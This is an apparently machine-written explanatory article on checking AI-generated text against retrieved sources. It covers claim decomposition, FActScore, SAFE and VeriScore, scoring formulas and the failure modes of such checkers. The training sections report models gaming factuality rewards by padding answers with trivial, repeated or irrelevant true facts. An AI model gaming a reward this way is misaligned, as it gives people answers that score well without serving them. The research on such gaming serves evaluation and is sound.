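# The limits of checking AI-generated text against retrieved sources

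## How is generated text checked against outside sources?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text in which true and false statements look alike. One way to tell them apart is to check the text against outside sources. A program splits the text into single statements, searches Wikipedia or the web for passages relevant to each one, and labels each statement based on what it finds. Most later work builds on systems from 2023 and 2024, which were designed mainly to compare models. Developers have since used the method in training models, and in principle it could also check an answer before anyone reads it.

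The generator is the model that wrote the text, and a claim is a single statement in that text that can be true or false. The checker, usually another language model with a search tool, labels each claim "supported", "contradicted", or "not enough information". The passages it bases these labels on are the evidence. A passage supports a claim when someone reading it in the ordinary way would take it to mean that the claim is true.

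### Why one label is not enough

Long answers are rarely all right or all wrong, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not enough. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) examined short biographies that ChatGPT wrote of people with Wikipedia pages. A typical biography contained about 155 words and 35 separate facts, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts it did not.

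A reader learns little from a single label on a long generated text. If a generator gets each claim wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, an answer of 30 claims has a 79% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95³⁰). Most answers of that length from this rather good generator would be labeled "contains errors", and so would nearly every one from a much worse generator. The label also wouldn't show which sentence needs fixing.

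Models can rank differently depending on whether errors are counted by claim or by answer. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, gives both figures for four models. Two older ones, o3 and GPT-4o, had about the same share of incorrect claims (12.7% and 12.9%), but 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major error, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. The gaps are small, but o3 also made more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8), and a response with more claims has more chances to contain an error.

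Some evaluations still give a whole answer a single label. For its September 2026 system card (a report on a model's safety tests) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured whether the model made any error in conversations where users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. This is a sensible way to track whether a new model does better on hard cases, but someone who wants to know which sentence to distrust needs a verdict on each claim.

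### From a text to a list of verdicts

The checker first splits the text into claims that it can check one at a time, a step called decomposition. For example, suppose a chatbot's answer includes the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes, both in chemistry." This invented sentence contains four claims: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won two Nobel Prizes, and both were in chemistry.

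"Both were in chemistry" can't be checked on its own, so the next step rewrites the claim to make sense without the rest of the text, as "Both of Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes were in chemistry." The checker then turns the claim into a search query and retrieves passages that may be relevant from a document collection or the web. One of these passages lists the 1903 prize as a prize in physics. A language model takes the claim and the passages together and returns a verdict, in this case "contradicted". Once all four claims have verdicts, the checker calculates the share that are supported, which here is three out of four, or 75%.

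The procedure comes from earlier work on checking politicians' statements and viral posts. *Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models* (Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer version used in that setting. A program first picks out the statements that contain a claim ("I loved the movie Oppenheimer" does not), then the claims that are worth checking. It looks these up in a database of earlier fact-checks and searches for evidence only if it finds no match. After retrieval, it discards sentences irrelevant to the claim, and some systems also explain the verdict. Few systems include every step. The database lookup in particular is of little use for checking generated text, because fact-checkers have had no reason to investigate most of what a chatbot writes about, for example, a minor actor.

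### Three founding systems

FActScore, a 2023 system by Min and colleagues, established the basic method, which is to measure the share of a text's "atomic facts" (short statements with one piece of information each) that a chosen source supports. It checked biographies against Wikipedia, a deliberately easy case because biographies consist mostly of plain facts and Wikipedia covers people well. The first scores came from human annotators. One group corrected a list of facts that a language model had drawn from each biography, and a second group marked each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the prompt. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine, 71.5%.

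Min and colleagues then automated the checking. Their program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and gives them to a language model, along with the fact and the question "True or False?". The best versions came within two percentage points of the human scores. That figure compares averages, however, which can be accurate even when individual verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately than a smaller model did, but its errors leaned towards "supported", which inflated some of the overall scores. Min and colleagues warn that the automatic version makes mistakes on individual facts.

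The score has three stated assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, every fact has equal weight, and the source does not contradict itself. Because of the equal weighting, a wrong middle name lowers a text's score as much as an invented criminal conviction.

In March 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. This let the method cover almost any topic but required extra steps. FActScore can check a claim like "His notable film credits include *The Game*" because it already has the subject's Wikipedia article to consult, but a Google search needs the person's name. SAFE therefore has a language model rewrite each claim to replace vague references, then decide whether the claim is relevant enough to check. A language-model agent then issues web search queries for each remaining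 claim and judges it from the results, as *ElementCheck* (2026) summarises the design. The agent may search Google several times for one claim, so that later searches can look for what earlier ones missed. Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts with those of human annotators, but only on FActScore's biographies.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticize that last restriction in *VERISCORE*, but their main objection to both predecessors is that much of what a chatbot writes can't be confirmed by a source. In one of their examples, an answer compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero cape, and SAFE extracts the comparison as a fact to be checked. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. In text by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, it found 2.31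 such claims per sentence in continuations of passages from non-fiction books and 0.03 in stories.

VeriScore also extracts and rewrites claims in a single step. The model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace "he" with a name as it extracts the claim. VeriScore then uses the claim, unchanged, as a Google search query. The checker receives the title, link and short snippet of up to ten results, but does not open the pages.

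A claim counts as supported only if the search results support every part of it and contradict none. It counts as contradicted if some result contradicts a part that no result supports. Any other claim is inconclusive, including one on which the results disagree. Song and colleagues had people apply this rule to 320 claims, and they judged 55% supported, 42% inconclusive and under 3% contradicted. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore merges the last two groups into one, "unsupported". An unsupported claim in a published VeriScore result is therefore usually one that the search results didn't settle either way.

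More recent systems follow the same logic but combine the steps. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains one small model to extract and judge all the claims of a text in a single call, using evidence supplied in advance. *EAVer* (2026) uses one agent for the whole process. The agent rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low and groups the claims by the person or thing they concern. It searches only for groups with at least one claim rated medium or low, and one search can serve several claims. It judges the remaining groups from what the model learned in training, without consulting a source.

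### Adding up the verdicts

Write T for the number of claims the checker judged in an answer and S for the number it found supported. Factual precision is the share of checked claims that have support:

P = S / T

FActScore scores a model by averaging its precision, P, over all the answers in which it did not decline to respond. Because the score measures only precision, a model can raise it by writing less, as Min and colleagues point out. For example, an answer with a single supported sentence about a person's nationality scores 100%.

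SAFE's answer was to reward quantity as well. It sets a number K of supported claims that an answer should contain, and defines recall as the fraction of that target the answer reaches, capped at one:

R = min(S / K, 1)

The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either part is low:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), and 0 if S = 0

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, and the checker finds that seven are supported, one is contradicted, and two lack enough information to decide. If all ten count, precision is 7/10 = 0.70. If the checker excludes the two undecided claims, precision rises to 7/8 = 0.875, although the answer and the evidence are the same. With K = 20, recall is 7/20 = 0.35, and counting all ten claims gives an F1@K of 2 × 0.70 × 0.35 / 1.05, or about 0.47. Other answers score as follows with the same K.

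| Answer | Claims (T) | Supported (S) | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, all counted | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Same answer, two unsettled claims dropped | 8 | 7 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| A single safe claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Twice as long, same precision | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Four times as long, half unsupported | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

In the last row, an answer with twenty unsupported claims scores well above one with three. This happens because F1@K simplifies to 2S / (T + K) when S does not exceed K. Below that limit, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of finding support is greater than S / (T + K), which is half the current score. For the ten-claim answer, that threshold is 7/30, or 23%. Until an answer has K supported claims, adding a claim can therefore raise its expected score even if the claim will probably fail the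 check.

K is also rather arbitrary. VeriScore sets it to the median number of claims that the tested models produce on a given kind of task, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. Adding or removing a few talkative models therefore changes K. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a change in the pool shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. The treatment of replies with no checkable claims matters too. One model in that paper often gave such replies, and its precision on one test was 0.10 when they were scored as zero and 0.78 when they were left out. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) drops K and reports S next to precision. That seems better, since readers can see both quantities and weigh them.

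### Three uses, with different demands

Automatic checkers were first used to score models. Min and colleagues ran theirs on 6,500 biographies written by twelve models and by people, then ranked the models and the human writers together. A checker can be wrong quite often and still be useful for ranking, as long as it is wrong in the same way for everyone.

Screening a text before a reader sees it requires a much more reliable checker than scoring models does, because the system acts on each verdict by deleting the claim, flagging it, or sending it back for rewriting. For example, a checker might catch 90% of false claims and wrongly flag 10% of true ones. If the generator's base rate, the share of its claims that are false before any check, is 5%, then out of 1,000 claims the checker flags 45 of the 50 false ones and 95 of the 950 true ones. About two in three flags are false alarms. The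 same checker would work reasonably well for scoring. It would rate 86% of this generator's claims as true, compared with 74% for a generator with a 20% base rate. Both scores are too low, but they rank the generators correctly. A good record in ranking models is therefore weak evidence that a checker is fit for screening.

The third use is as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Chen and colleagues, at Meta, used VeriScore as the scoring program. The original took about two minutes per answer, so they first cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel on a large cluster. In their early runs, training for a high score also led to answers that had high precision and many supported claims but mostly failed to address the question. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", one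 model said he was an immigration attorney and then recited a string of correct facts about immigration law.

Neither precision nor F1@K can catch this, because neither measures whether a claim is relevant to the question. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with a reward for precision alone, its average precision on six tests rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge model preferred its answers to the untrained model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. When they added a reward for the number of supported claims, precision rose further, to 74.5%, but the preference rate fell to 36.9%. They then paired the precision reward with a bonus for answers that a judge model preferred to the untrained model's. Precision ended at 68.1%, the number of supported claims rose by 23%, and the preference rate rose to 54.4%.

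Researchers dispute how much of such gains is real. VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final grade (in different implementations), and no human checked the results. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five training methods of this family, including Meta's, and found almost no improvement over the untrained model on a common test. They trained their version of the Meta method for only a tenth of the original steps, so their finding does not refute the original result. They also found supported but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers, regardless of the method, and the Meta reward rose with the number of such claims. Removing these claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points.

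Some developers prefer not to use search during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces search with a checklist of facts prepared beforehand and a model trained to estimate truthfulness, then uses retrieval for the final evaluation.

### Searching before and checking after

All of this checking happens after the generator has finished. Many chatbots also search while they write, which is easy to confuse with checking because both processes give search results to a language model. A generator that searches bases its query on the user's question and uses the results to write an answer, but its sentences need not follow from any of the pages it retrieved. A checker bases its query on a claim already in the text and has to assess whether the results support that claim. Both processes serve grounding, which means tying a text's claims to identified sources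 that support them, but only checking tests whether the sources actually support the claims.

PerplexityAI had a search engine and could have scored 100% on FActScore by copying from the right Wikipedia article, but it scored 71.5%. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported facts and found that a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted 13 of them. In one case, PerplexityAI had changed a baseball player's "Pitcher of the Week" award to "Pitcher of the Year". Its citations didn't indicate which sentences were supported, since 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones had a citation.

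Generators have become much better at using outside sources as they write. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, the highest error rate is 5.7%, on biography prompts from FActScore. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, the highest is 37.7%, on the same kind of prompt. The comparison is rough because the charts cover different sets of models, but it suggests that searching during writing removes many of the errors that a later check would have caught.

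This affects whether the later check is worth doing. At one query per claim, checking a ChatGPT biography like those Min and colleagues collected takes about 35 searches and 35 judgements, though the text takes less than a minute to read. If the generator has already searched, many of the checker's searches may return pages the generator used. A second reading can help if the generator misread a page, but if the page itself was wrong, the checker is likely to find the same page and approve the error.

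A claim can be supported by a source and still be false. Min and colleagues designed FActScore to measure agreement with a source the user has chosen to trust, and they make no claim about truth beyond that. Their own sample includes a case where Wikipedia, the trusted source, was unreliable. PerplexityAI wrote that the 2014 film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a first-time director. Wikipedia had a sentence to the same effect that cited a news article, but the article did not support it, and a table elsewhere in Wikipedia listed only one award. A human annotator noticed the conflict, whereas a checker that retrieved only the sentence would have marked the claim as supported.

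## What is lost when a text is cut into single claims?

A checker evaluates claims extracted from a text, and a claim can differ in meaning from the sentence it came from, so errors can arise before the checker searches for sources. A text can also mislead when all its claims are true, because readers draw conclusions from the order of the facts and from what is left out.

### How claims lose their meaning

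The most familiar problem is lost context. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles where the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. A program might extract the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", which seems complete. But a search may find pages where Smith opposes regulating AI or health care, and the checker would then reject a true statement. Lost context can also produce false support. The claim "Miller has been described as an architect" might match a page about a man who designs buildings, when the original sentence described Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies.

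Sometimes a claim loses a condition when it is extracted. In an example from *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), SAFE extracted the claim "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more" from a chatbot's answer that had predicted this only if demand for gold jewelry disappeared.

Decomposition can also drop the relations between facts. Suppose an answer includes the sentence "The bank failed because it had lent too much to a shipping company." Decomposition may yield "the bank failed" and "the bank lent heavily to a shipping company", which can both be true even if the loans didn't cause the failure. The relations expressed by words such as "after" and "whereas" are just as easy to lose.

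Other extracted claims are opinions that should have been left out. For example, a program may extract "The American flag is iconic" from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". VeriScore was built to avoid this fault.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues had four annotators read 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from chatbot answers. The annotators judged 12.7% of the claims incomplete. Of these, 51% had lost a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous reference, and 6% made a comparison without naming both sides. The answers also contained an average of 1.24 relations of time or cause that no claim captured. The sample covered only 14 prompts, but it suggests that SAFE's rewriting step, which replaces vague references, does not restore lost conditions, the most common fault.

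An incomplete claim can receive the wrong verdict. When people repaired the incomplete claims in a second sample, 24.9% of them received a different verdict, with many fewer supported and many more contradicted. If one claim in eight is incomplete and a quarter of those get the wrong verdict, about 3% of all verdicts are affected. This estimate is rough because the answers in the second sample were chosen for having many such faults. The direction of the error matters more than its size, because it makes answers look more accurate than they are.

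### Repairing the claims

VeriFact, built by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, adds a repair step to SAFE. Three language models check for incomplete claims and missing relations. If any of them flags a problem, VeriFact adds the missing context to the incomplete claim or writes a new claim for the missing relation. Together the models found 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing relations that human annotators identified. They also raised many false alarms, but these do little harm because a complete claim usually stays correct when a model rewrites it.

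By GPT-4o's count, this reduced the share of incomplete claims from 56.7% with SAFE to 22.5%, and missing relations from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer. The 56.7% is far above the human annotators' 12.7%, partly because the test used difficult answers and perhaps also because models report too many problems. GPT-4o was both the grader and one of the three models in the repair step, which could have made the result look better than it was. A version without GPT-4o in the repair step still reduced the share to 26.3%.

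Claimify, a system by Metropolitansky and Larson at Microsoft, leaves things out more readily. A language model first removes the uncheckable parts of each sentence, such as "iconic" in the flag example. If a sentence is ambiguous, the model then judges whether readers who saw the question and the surrounding text would agree on its meaning. If they would not, Claimify discards the whole sentence. It discarded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the model. It splits the remaining sentences into claims and adds inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

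Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Its claims captured 87.6% of the checkable information and left out 88.8% of the uncheckable information. SAFE captured about as much checkable information (87.4%) but left out only 26.2% of the uncheckable information. VeriScore left out nearly all the uncheckable information but captured only 56.1% of the checkable information. A precision score from VeriScore may therefore cover little more than half of an answer's checkable content.

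Claimify does much less to prevent the loss of context. For each claim, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a second version with as much context as possible, searched for evidence for both, and compared the verdicts. Using Google search, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, compared with 11.9% to 13.0% for three other systems. Removing the ambiguity step did not significantly change the overall result. Some verdicts may have differed only because the searches returned different results, and the test does not show which verdict was right.

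*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps qualifiers with the claim but scores them separately. One example is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." A system that extracts only very short facts may check the population figure without the date, and one that keeps the sentence whole must reject all of it if the year is wrong. TriQua stores the population of 64.5 million as the core fact and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. It searches for all three together but scores each one separately, so a claim with the wrong year loses one point out of three.

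TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points on 157 biographies by ChatGPT, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. The gain seems to come from partial credit, since the average error rose to 9.2 points when Liu, Thoma and Rettinger scored each fact and its qualifiers as one claim. The test also suits TriQua because the human scores were also percentages calculated from very short facts.

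### Does finer splitting improve the verdict?

Splitting makes each judgement easier but adds opportunities for error. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, describe this trade-off with a simple model:

Accuracy on the whole text = A(whole) × (1 − e)

Accuracy after splitting = A(pieces) × (1 − E)

Here A is the checker's accuracy when nothing else goes wrong, e is the chance of a retrieval error with one search, and E is the combined chance of errors from splitting and from several searches. Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. If splitting the text raises a weak checker's A from 60% to 75%, its overall accuracy rises from 57% to 64%. A strong checker whose A rises only from 85% to 90% drops from 81% to 77% overall.

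Hu and colleagues tested this with three checkers from 2023 and 2024. AlignScore and MiniCheck are small models built to judge whether a passage supports a claim, and GPT-4o-mini is a general model. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing scores 50%.

| Checker and text | No splitting | VeriScore's claims | FActScore's claims |
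|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, single statements from Wikipedia | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| MiniCheck, single statements from Wikipedia | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| MiniCheck, ChatGPT answers | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ChatGPT answers | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

MiniCheck lost nine points on short statements when FActScore split them into pieces first. AlignScore gained two points, but that could be chance because there were only 382 statements. GPT-4o-mini's results suggest that how the text is split matters, as well as how strong the checker is. It did worse with FActScore's 8.7 claims per answer and slightly better with VeriScore's 5.1. When a model reviewed FActScore's claims for splitting errors and revised them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. Much of the loss therefore came from bad splits. In a separate test on texts of one to nine sentences, the best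 number of pieces was never greater than the number of sentences.

More recent models have not changed the finding for short statements. In August 2026, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger gave Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, a set of claims along with the evidence needed to judge them. Judging each claim whole gave an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 86.2%, against 85.9% with TriQua's splitting and 83.6% with VeriScore's. With a smaller Qwen model, TriQua scored four points lower than judging claims whole. A claim is rejected if any of its pieces is rejected, so each extra piece adds another chance of rejecting a true claim. Because the evidence was supplied, the test did not measure whether splitting improves the search for evidence, as narrower claims may do. Still, someone who needs one verdict on a short statement has little reason to split it. The case for splitting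 is stronger in a long answer, where a reader needs to know which part is wrong.

### A false story made of true statements

Suppose Mike is violent towards his girlfriend Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If an account puts the evening with John before the violence, readers will conclude that Amy's behaviour provoked Mike. Each event happened, so a checker that looks at them one by one will find nothing wrong.

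Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, use this example to introduce MontageLie, a test made of such accounts. They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model listed the events of each summary in order, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new account one event at a time, presenting each event as happening after the one before it. In the easiest version, 80% to 90% of all pairs of events were in the wrong order, and in the hardest, 5% to 15% were. Annotators read 200 of the false accounts and found that nearly all changed the meaning of the original but left the individual events intact.

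Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker would score a randomly chosen true account above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 50%, and FActScore scored 50.5%. The model behind it, GPT-4o-mini, reached 64.2% when it compared the whole account with the source. Its score was 68.8% on the easiest version and 58.6% on the hardest.

Their own remedy, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions that have no place in time. It checks each one, then compares the order of the correct events with their order in the source. An account with only correct events still loses points if they are in the wrong order. DoveScore reached 65.3%, which is much better than FActScore but hardly better than reading the whole text.

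All the models in this test were small or are now old, and a current one would probably do much better at reading whole accounts. But a better model would not help FActScore, because every claim it checks is supported. FActScore could catch the lie only if the decomposition included claims about order, such as "Mike became violent after Amy went out with John".

### What an answer leaves out

Precision doesn't measure omissions, because an omitted fact leaves no claim to check. An answer that lists a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous side effect can score 100%.

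One response is to compare the answer with a list of facts that it might have included. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built such lists for 1,096 questions. For the 447 questions from Reddit, they took the facts from popular human answers. For the 649 from chatbot conversations, they pooled the supported claims from four models' answers. Recall is the share of listed facts that an answer contains. Unlike the recall term in F1@K, this measure gives no credit for true facts not on the list.

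In one example, a user asks why English is not the official language of the United States when every official document is in English. (The question predates the March 2025 executive order that made English the official language.) The model Llama 3.1-70B replied that the country had no official language at the federal level, but didn't explain why. The reply scored 100% on precision and 33.7% on recall.

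These recall figures depend heavily on who wrote the list. GPT-4o's recall was 77.1% on the chatbot questions and 16.5% on the Reddit questions. The higher figure is inflated because GPT-4o's own answers had supplied some of the facts for the chatbot questions. The human answers to the Reddit questions yielded about 64 facts each, more than most readers need, so the lower figure doesn't mean that GPT-4o's answers there were bad. Recall also gives every fact the same weight, which makes it a poor measure of whether an answer omitted something vital.

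### Raising the score without knowing more

A model can also improve its precision by adding claims that are almost certain to pass. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*CORE*, 2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden could repeat "Biden is a human" ten times and get a perfect score. They trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, to write biographies full of trivial facts, and its FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0%. Training it to repeat easy facts raised the score to 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little factual knowledge, scored 82.2% with trivial facts.

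Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before the checker sees them. It starts with background statements that are true of nearly any subject, such as "this person exists", and estimates how likely each claim is given that background. The less likely the claim, the more informative it is:

weight = −log(probability of the claim given the background)

A claim with a 99% probability gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a 1% probability gets 4.6. Core then selects the set of claims that has the greatest total weight without any claim following from another. It also drops claims that the background already implies. With this filter, the ordinary biographies still scored 49.6%, but the trivial ones fell to 36.2% and the repetitive ones to 21.9%. GPT-2's trivial biographies fell to 0.7%.

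Ordinary answers contain much less padding of this kind. When *DnDScore* (2024) applied Core to claims from several splitting methods, most scores changed by less than two percentage points. The filter matters more when developers train a model to raise its score. Even then, Core's tests for informative and distinct claims would not stop a model from answering a question about Leon Wildes with facts about immigration law. Preventing this requires a separate check for relevance, which Jiang and colleagues offer as an option.

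Relevance is also part of the training reward that Chen and colleagues designed in 2025. For an answer with T claims, S of them supported, the reward is:

R = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight of detail and μ sets the weight of preference. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term is almost the same as precision. Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also penalizes very short answers. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 0.50, an answer with ten scores 0.91 and an answer with fifty scores 0.98. This may help explain why training on that term alone increased the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 30.0.

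They compared this approach with two simpler ones. The first trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers. The second then trained that model on pairs of answers to favour the more precise one. To keep it from learning that shorter is better, they used only pairs of similar length. The table gives averages over six tests, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred an answer to the untrained model's.

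| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitating precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then pairs of answers | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reward without the detail term (λ = 0) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Reward with a small detail term (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| Reward with a large detail term (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

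Imitation made the model more precise, but the model also said less. Training with the reward avoided this loss of content, and Chen and colleagues chose the version without the detail term as their main model. With a large detail term, answers contained many more supported claims, but unsupported claims also rose from 10.8 to 17.0 per answer, and GPT-4o rated the answers less favorably.

### Keeping more of the text together

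Some recent systems try to avoid losing context in the first place. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to identify the relations in a sentence, such as cause, time and comparison, before splitting it. The training rewarded splits that were complete and faithful to the sentence and that led the checker to the right verdict.

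Across six tests, this method had an average F1 score of 71.8%, compared with 69.8% for VeriScore's splitting method and 65.5% for FActScore's. It produced an average of 8.1 claims per text, while FActScore's produced 22.9. Magomere and colleagues used MiniCheck as the checker in both training and testing, so the gain may be smaller with other checkers.

*ElementCheck* splits only complex sentences. It identifies the people, things and dates in a sentence and maps the links between them. If these form a single compact network, it checks the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it checks each link separately, using the full sentence as context. If some links remain unresolved, it turns them into new claims and searches again.

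On 2,468 sentences that both systems judged, ElementCheck was about as good as VeriScore at separating supported sentences from the rest (73.8% against 74.4% balanced accuracy, not a significant difference). It did better than VeriScore when both also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from those without enough evidence (57.1% against 51.8%). It also made fewer judgements, checking about 17.5 sentences per answer while VeriScore checked 33.6 claims.

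The map of links seems to contribute little to this. In a test that sent the same share of sentences for closer checking each time, choosing them by their maps gave an accuracy of 66.1%, compared with 65.1% to 65.7% for choosing them at random, by length or by the number of things they mention. The second search mattered much more, raising accuracy from 55.3% to 70.5% in a version without the map-based selection.

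Checking whole sentences preserves the conditions and causal links within them, but not the relations between sentences. If each event in the story about Amy and Mike had its own sentence, the false version could still pass.

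## When a verdict is wrong, did the search or the judgement fail?

Even when decomposition leaves a claim intact, the checker can get it wrong in two ways. The search may miss the passage that settles the claim, or the model may draw the wrong conclusion from the passages it reads. Both lead to a wrong verdict, so overall accuracy doesn't show which one happened. The difference matters when deciding whether to pay for more searches, because a second search doesn't help if the model misread what the first one found.

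Let r be the share of claims whose evidence reaches the model, a the model's accuracy on those claims, and b its accuracy on the rest:

Accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose one checker finds the evidence for 75% of claims, judges 90% of these correctly and gets 10% of the others right. Another always finds the evidence but judges only 70% of claims correctly. Both are 70% accurate. If better searching supplies half of the first checker's missing evidence, its accuracy rises to 80%. Better searching doesn't help the second checker, because it already finds all the evidence.

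### Claims with known evidence

To tell search errors from judgement errors, researchers need claims for which people have already found the evidence. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) provides 185,445 of them. Annotators wrote short claims from sentences in Wikipedia and altered many of them, for example by negating them or swapping one person for another. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then labeled each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough information, and marked the sentences that justified the first two labels.

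The guidelines had to specify how much a reader may infer. Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, which seems to contradict the claim "Shakira is Canadian". But people can hold two citizenships, so the correct label was "not enough information" unless a page gave more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) later ran a contest, FEVER 2.0, in which participants wrote claims meant to fool each other's checkers.

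FEVER's claims are artificial, so *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had investigated. Annotators turned each investigation into questions with answers from the web. A new annotator then judged the claim from the questions and answers alone. If this verdict still differed from the original after another round, the claim was dropped. AVeriTeC adds a fourth label, for claims with conflicting evidence or claims that mislead by leaving out context.

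In earlier checkers, search was often the weak point. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 failures of their 2018 checker. It had retrieved no correct evidence in 58% of them and had misjudged suitable evidence in 14%. Schlichtkrull and colleagues looked at 20 claims and found that their program's Google searches had turned up useful evidence for nine. Searching Google with the human annotators' questions would have found it for 16. It was natural to conclude that checkers should search more, and many newer ones search repeatedly.

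### When the evidence is easy to find

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested whether repeated searching helps. They took 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC, and traced each claim's known evidence from the document collection to the verdict. The judge, the model that reads the passages and gives the verdict, was a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, which is small by current standards. It read at most eight passages per claim.

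The checker assessed every claim under two conditions. In the first, it searched only evidence the annotators had used, which was 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and a separate small set of questions and answers for each AVeriTeC claim. In the second, it searched the full collections, which held 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia and 55 million from archived web pages.

The simplest strategy was a single search with the claim as the query. Pavlíček and colleagues compared it with four that could search again:

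- A "gate" asks the model whether the passages are sufficient and, if not, what to search for next.
- A "ledger" first writes up to three questions, then searches for the answer to each.
- A "dependency controller" uses the answer to one question in the next, so it finds out who founded a company before asking where that person was born.
- An agent chooses its own searches and decides which pages to read.

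In the small stores, a single search brought the judge complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The other strategies used roughly two to nine times as many model calls and were no more accurate. The dependency controller was 14 to 23 points less accurate, largely because one of its many steps often failed. Pavlíček and colleagues had expected no gain from extra searching, since there was almost nothing left to find. They used the small stores to expose errors that happen after the search.

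With a single search, the checker got 62 of the 228 claims wrong, and in 56 of these cases the judge had the complete evidence. The largest group of errors was 34 claims that the annotators had labeled supported or contradicted but the checker had labeled "not enough information". The evidence was complete for 33 of them, even though that label suggests a failed search. In 15 of these 33 cases, the judge did not decide either way. In the other 18 it did, but a safety rule overturned its verdict.

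### How a correct reading became a wrong verdict

One of the 18 was a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The search returned a sentence saying that the holiday honors those contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, and it marked the passage as contradicting the claim. But it entered "supported" as the verdict, perhaps because the claim was phrased negatively.

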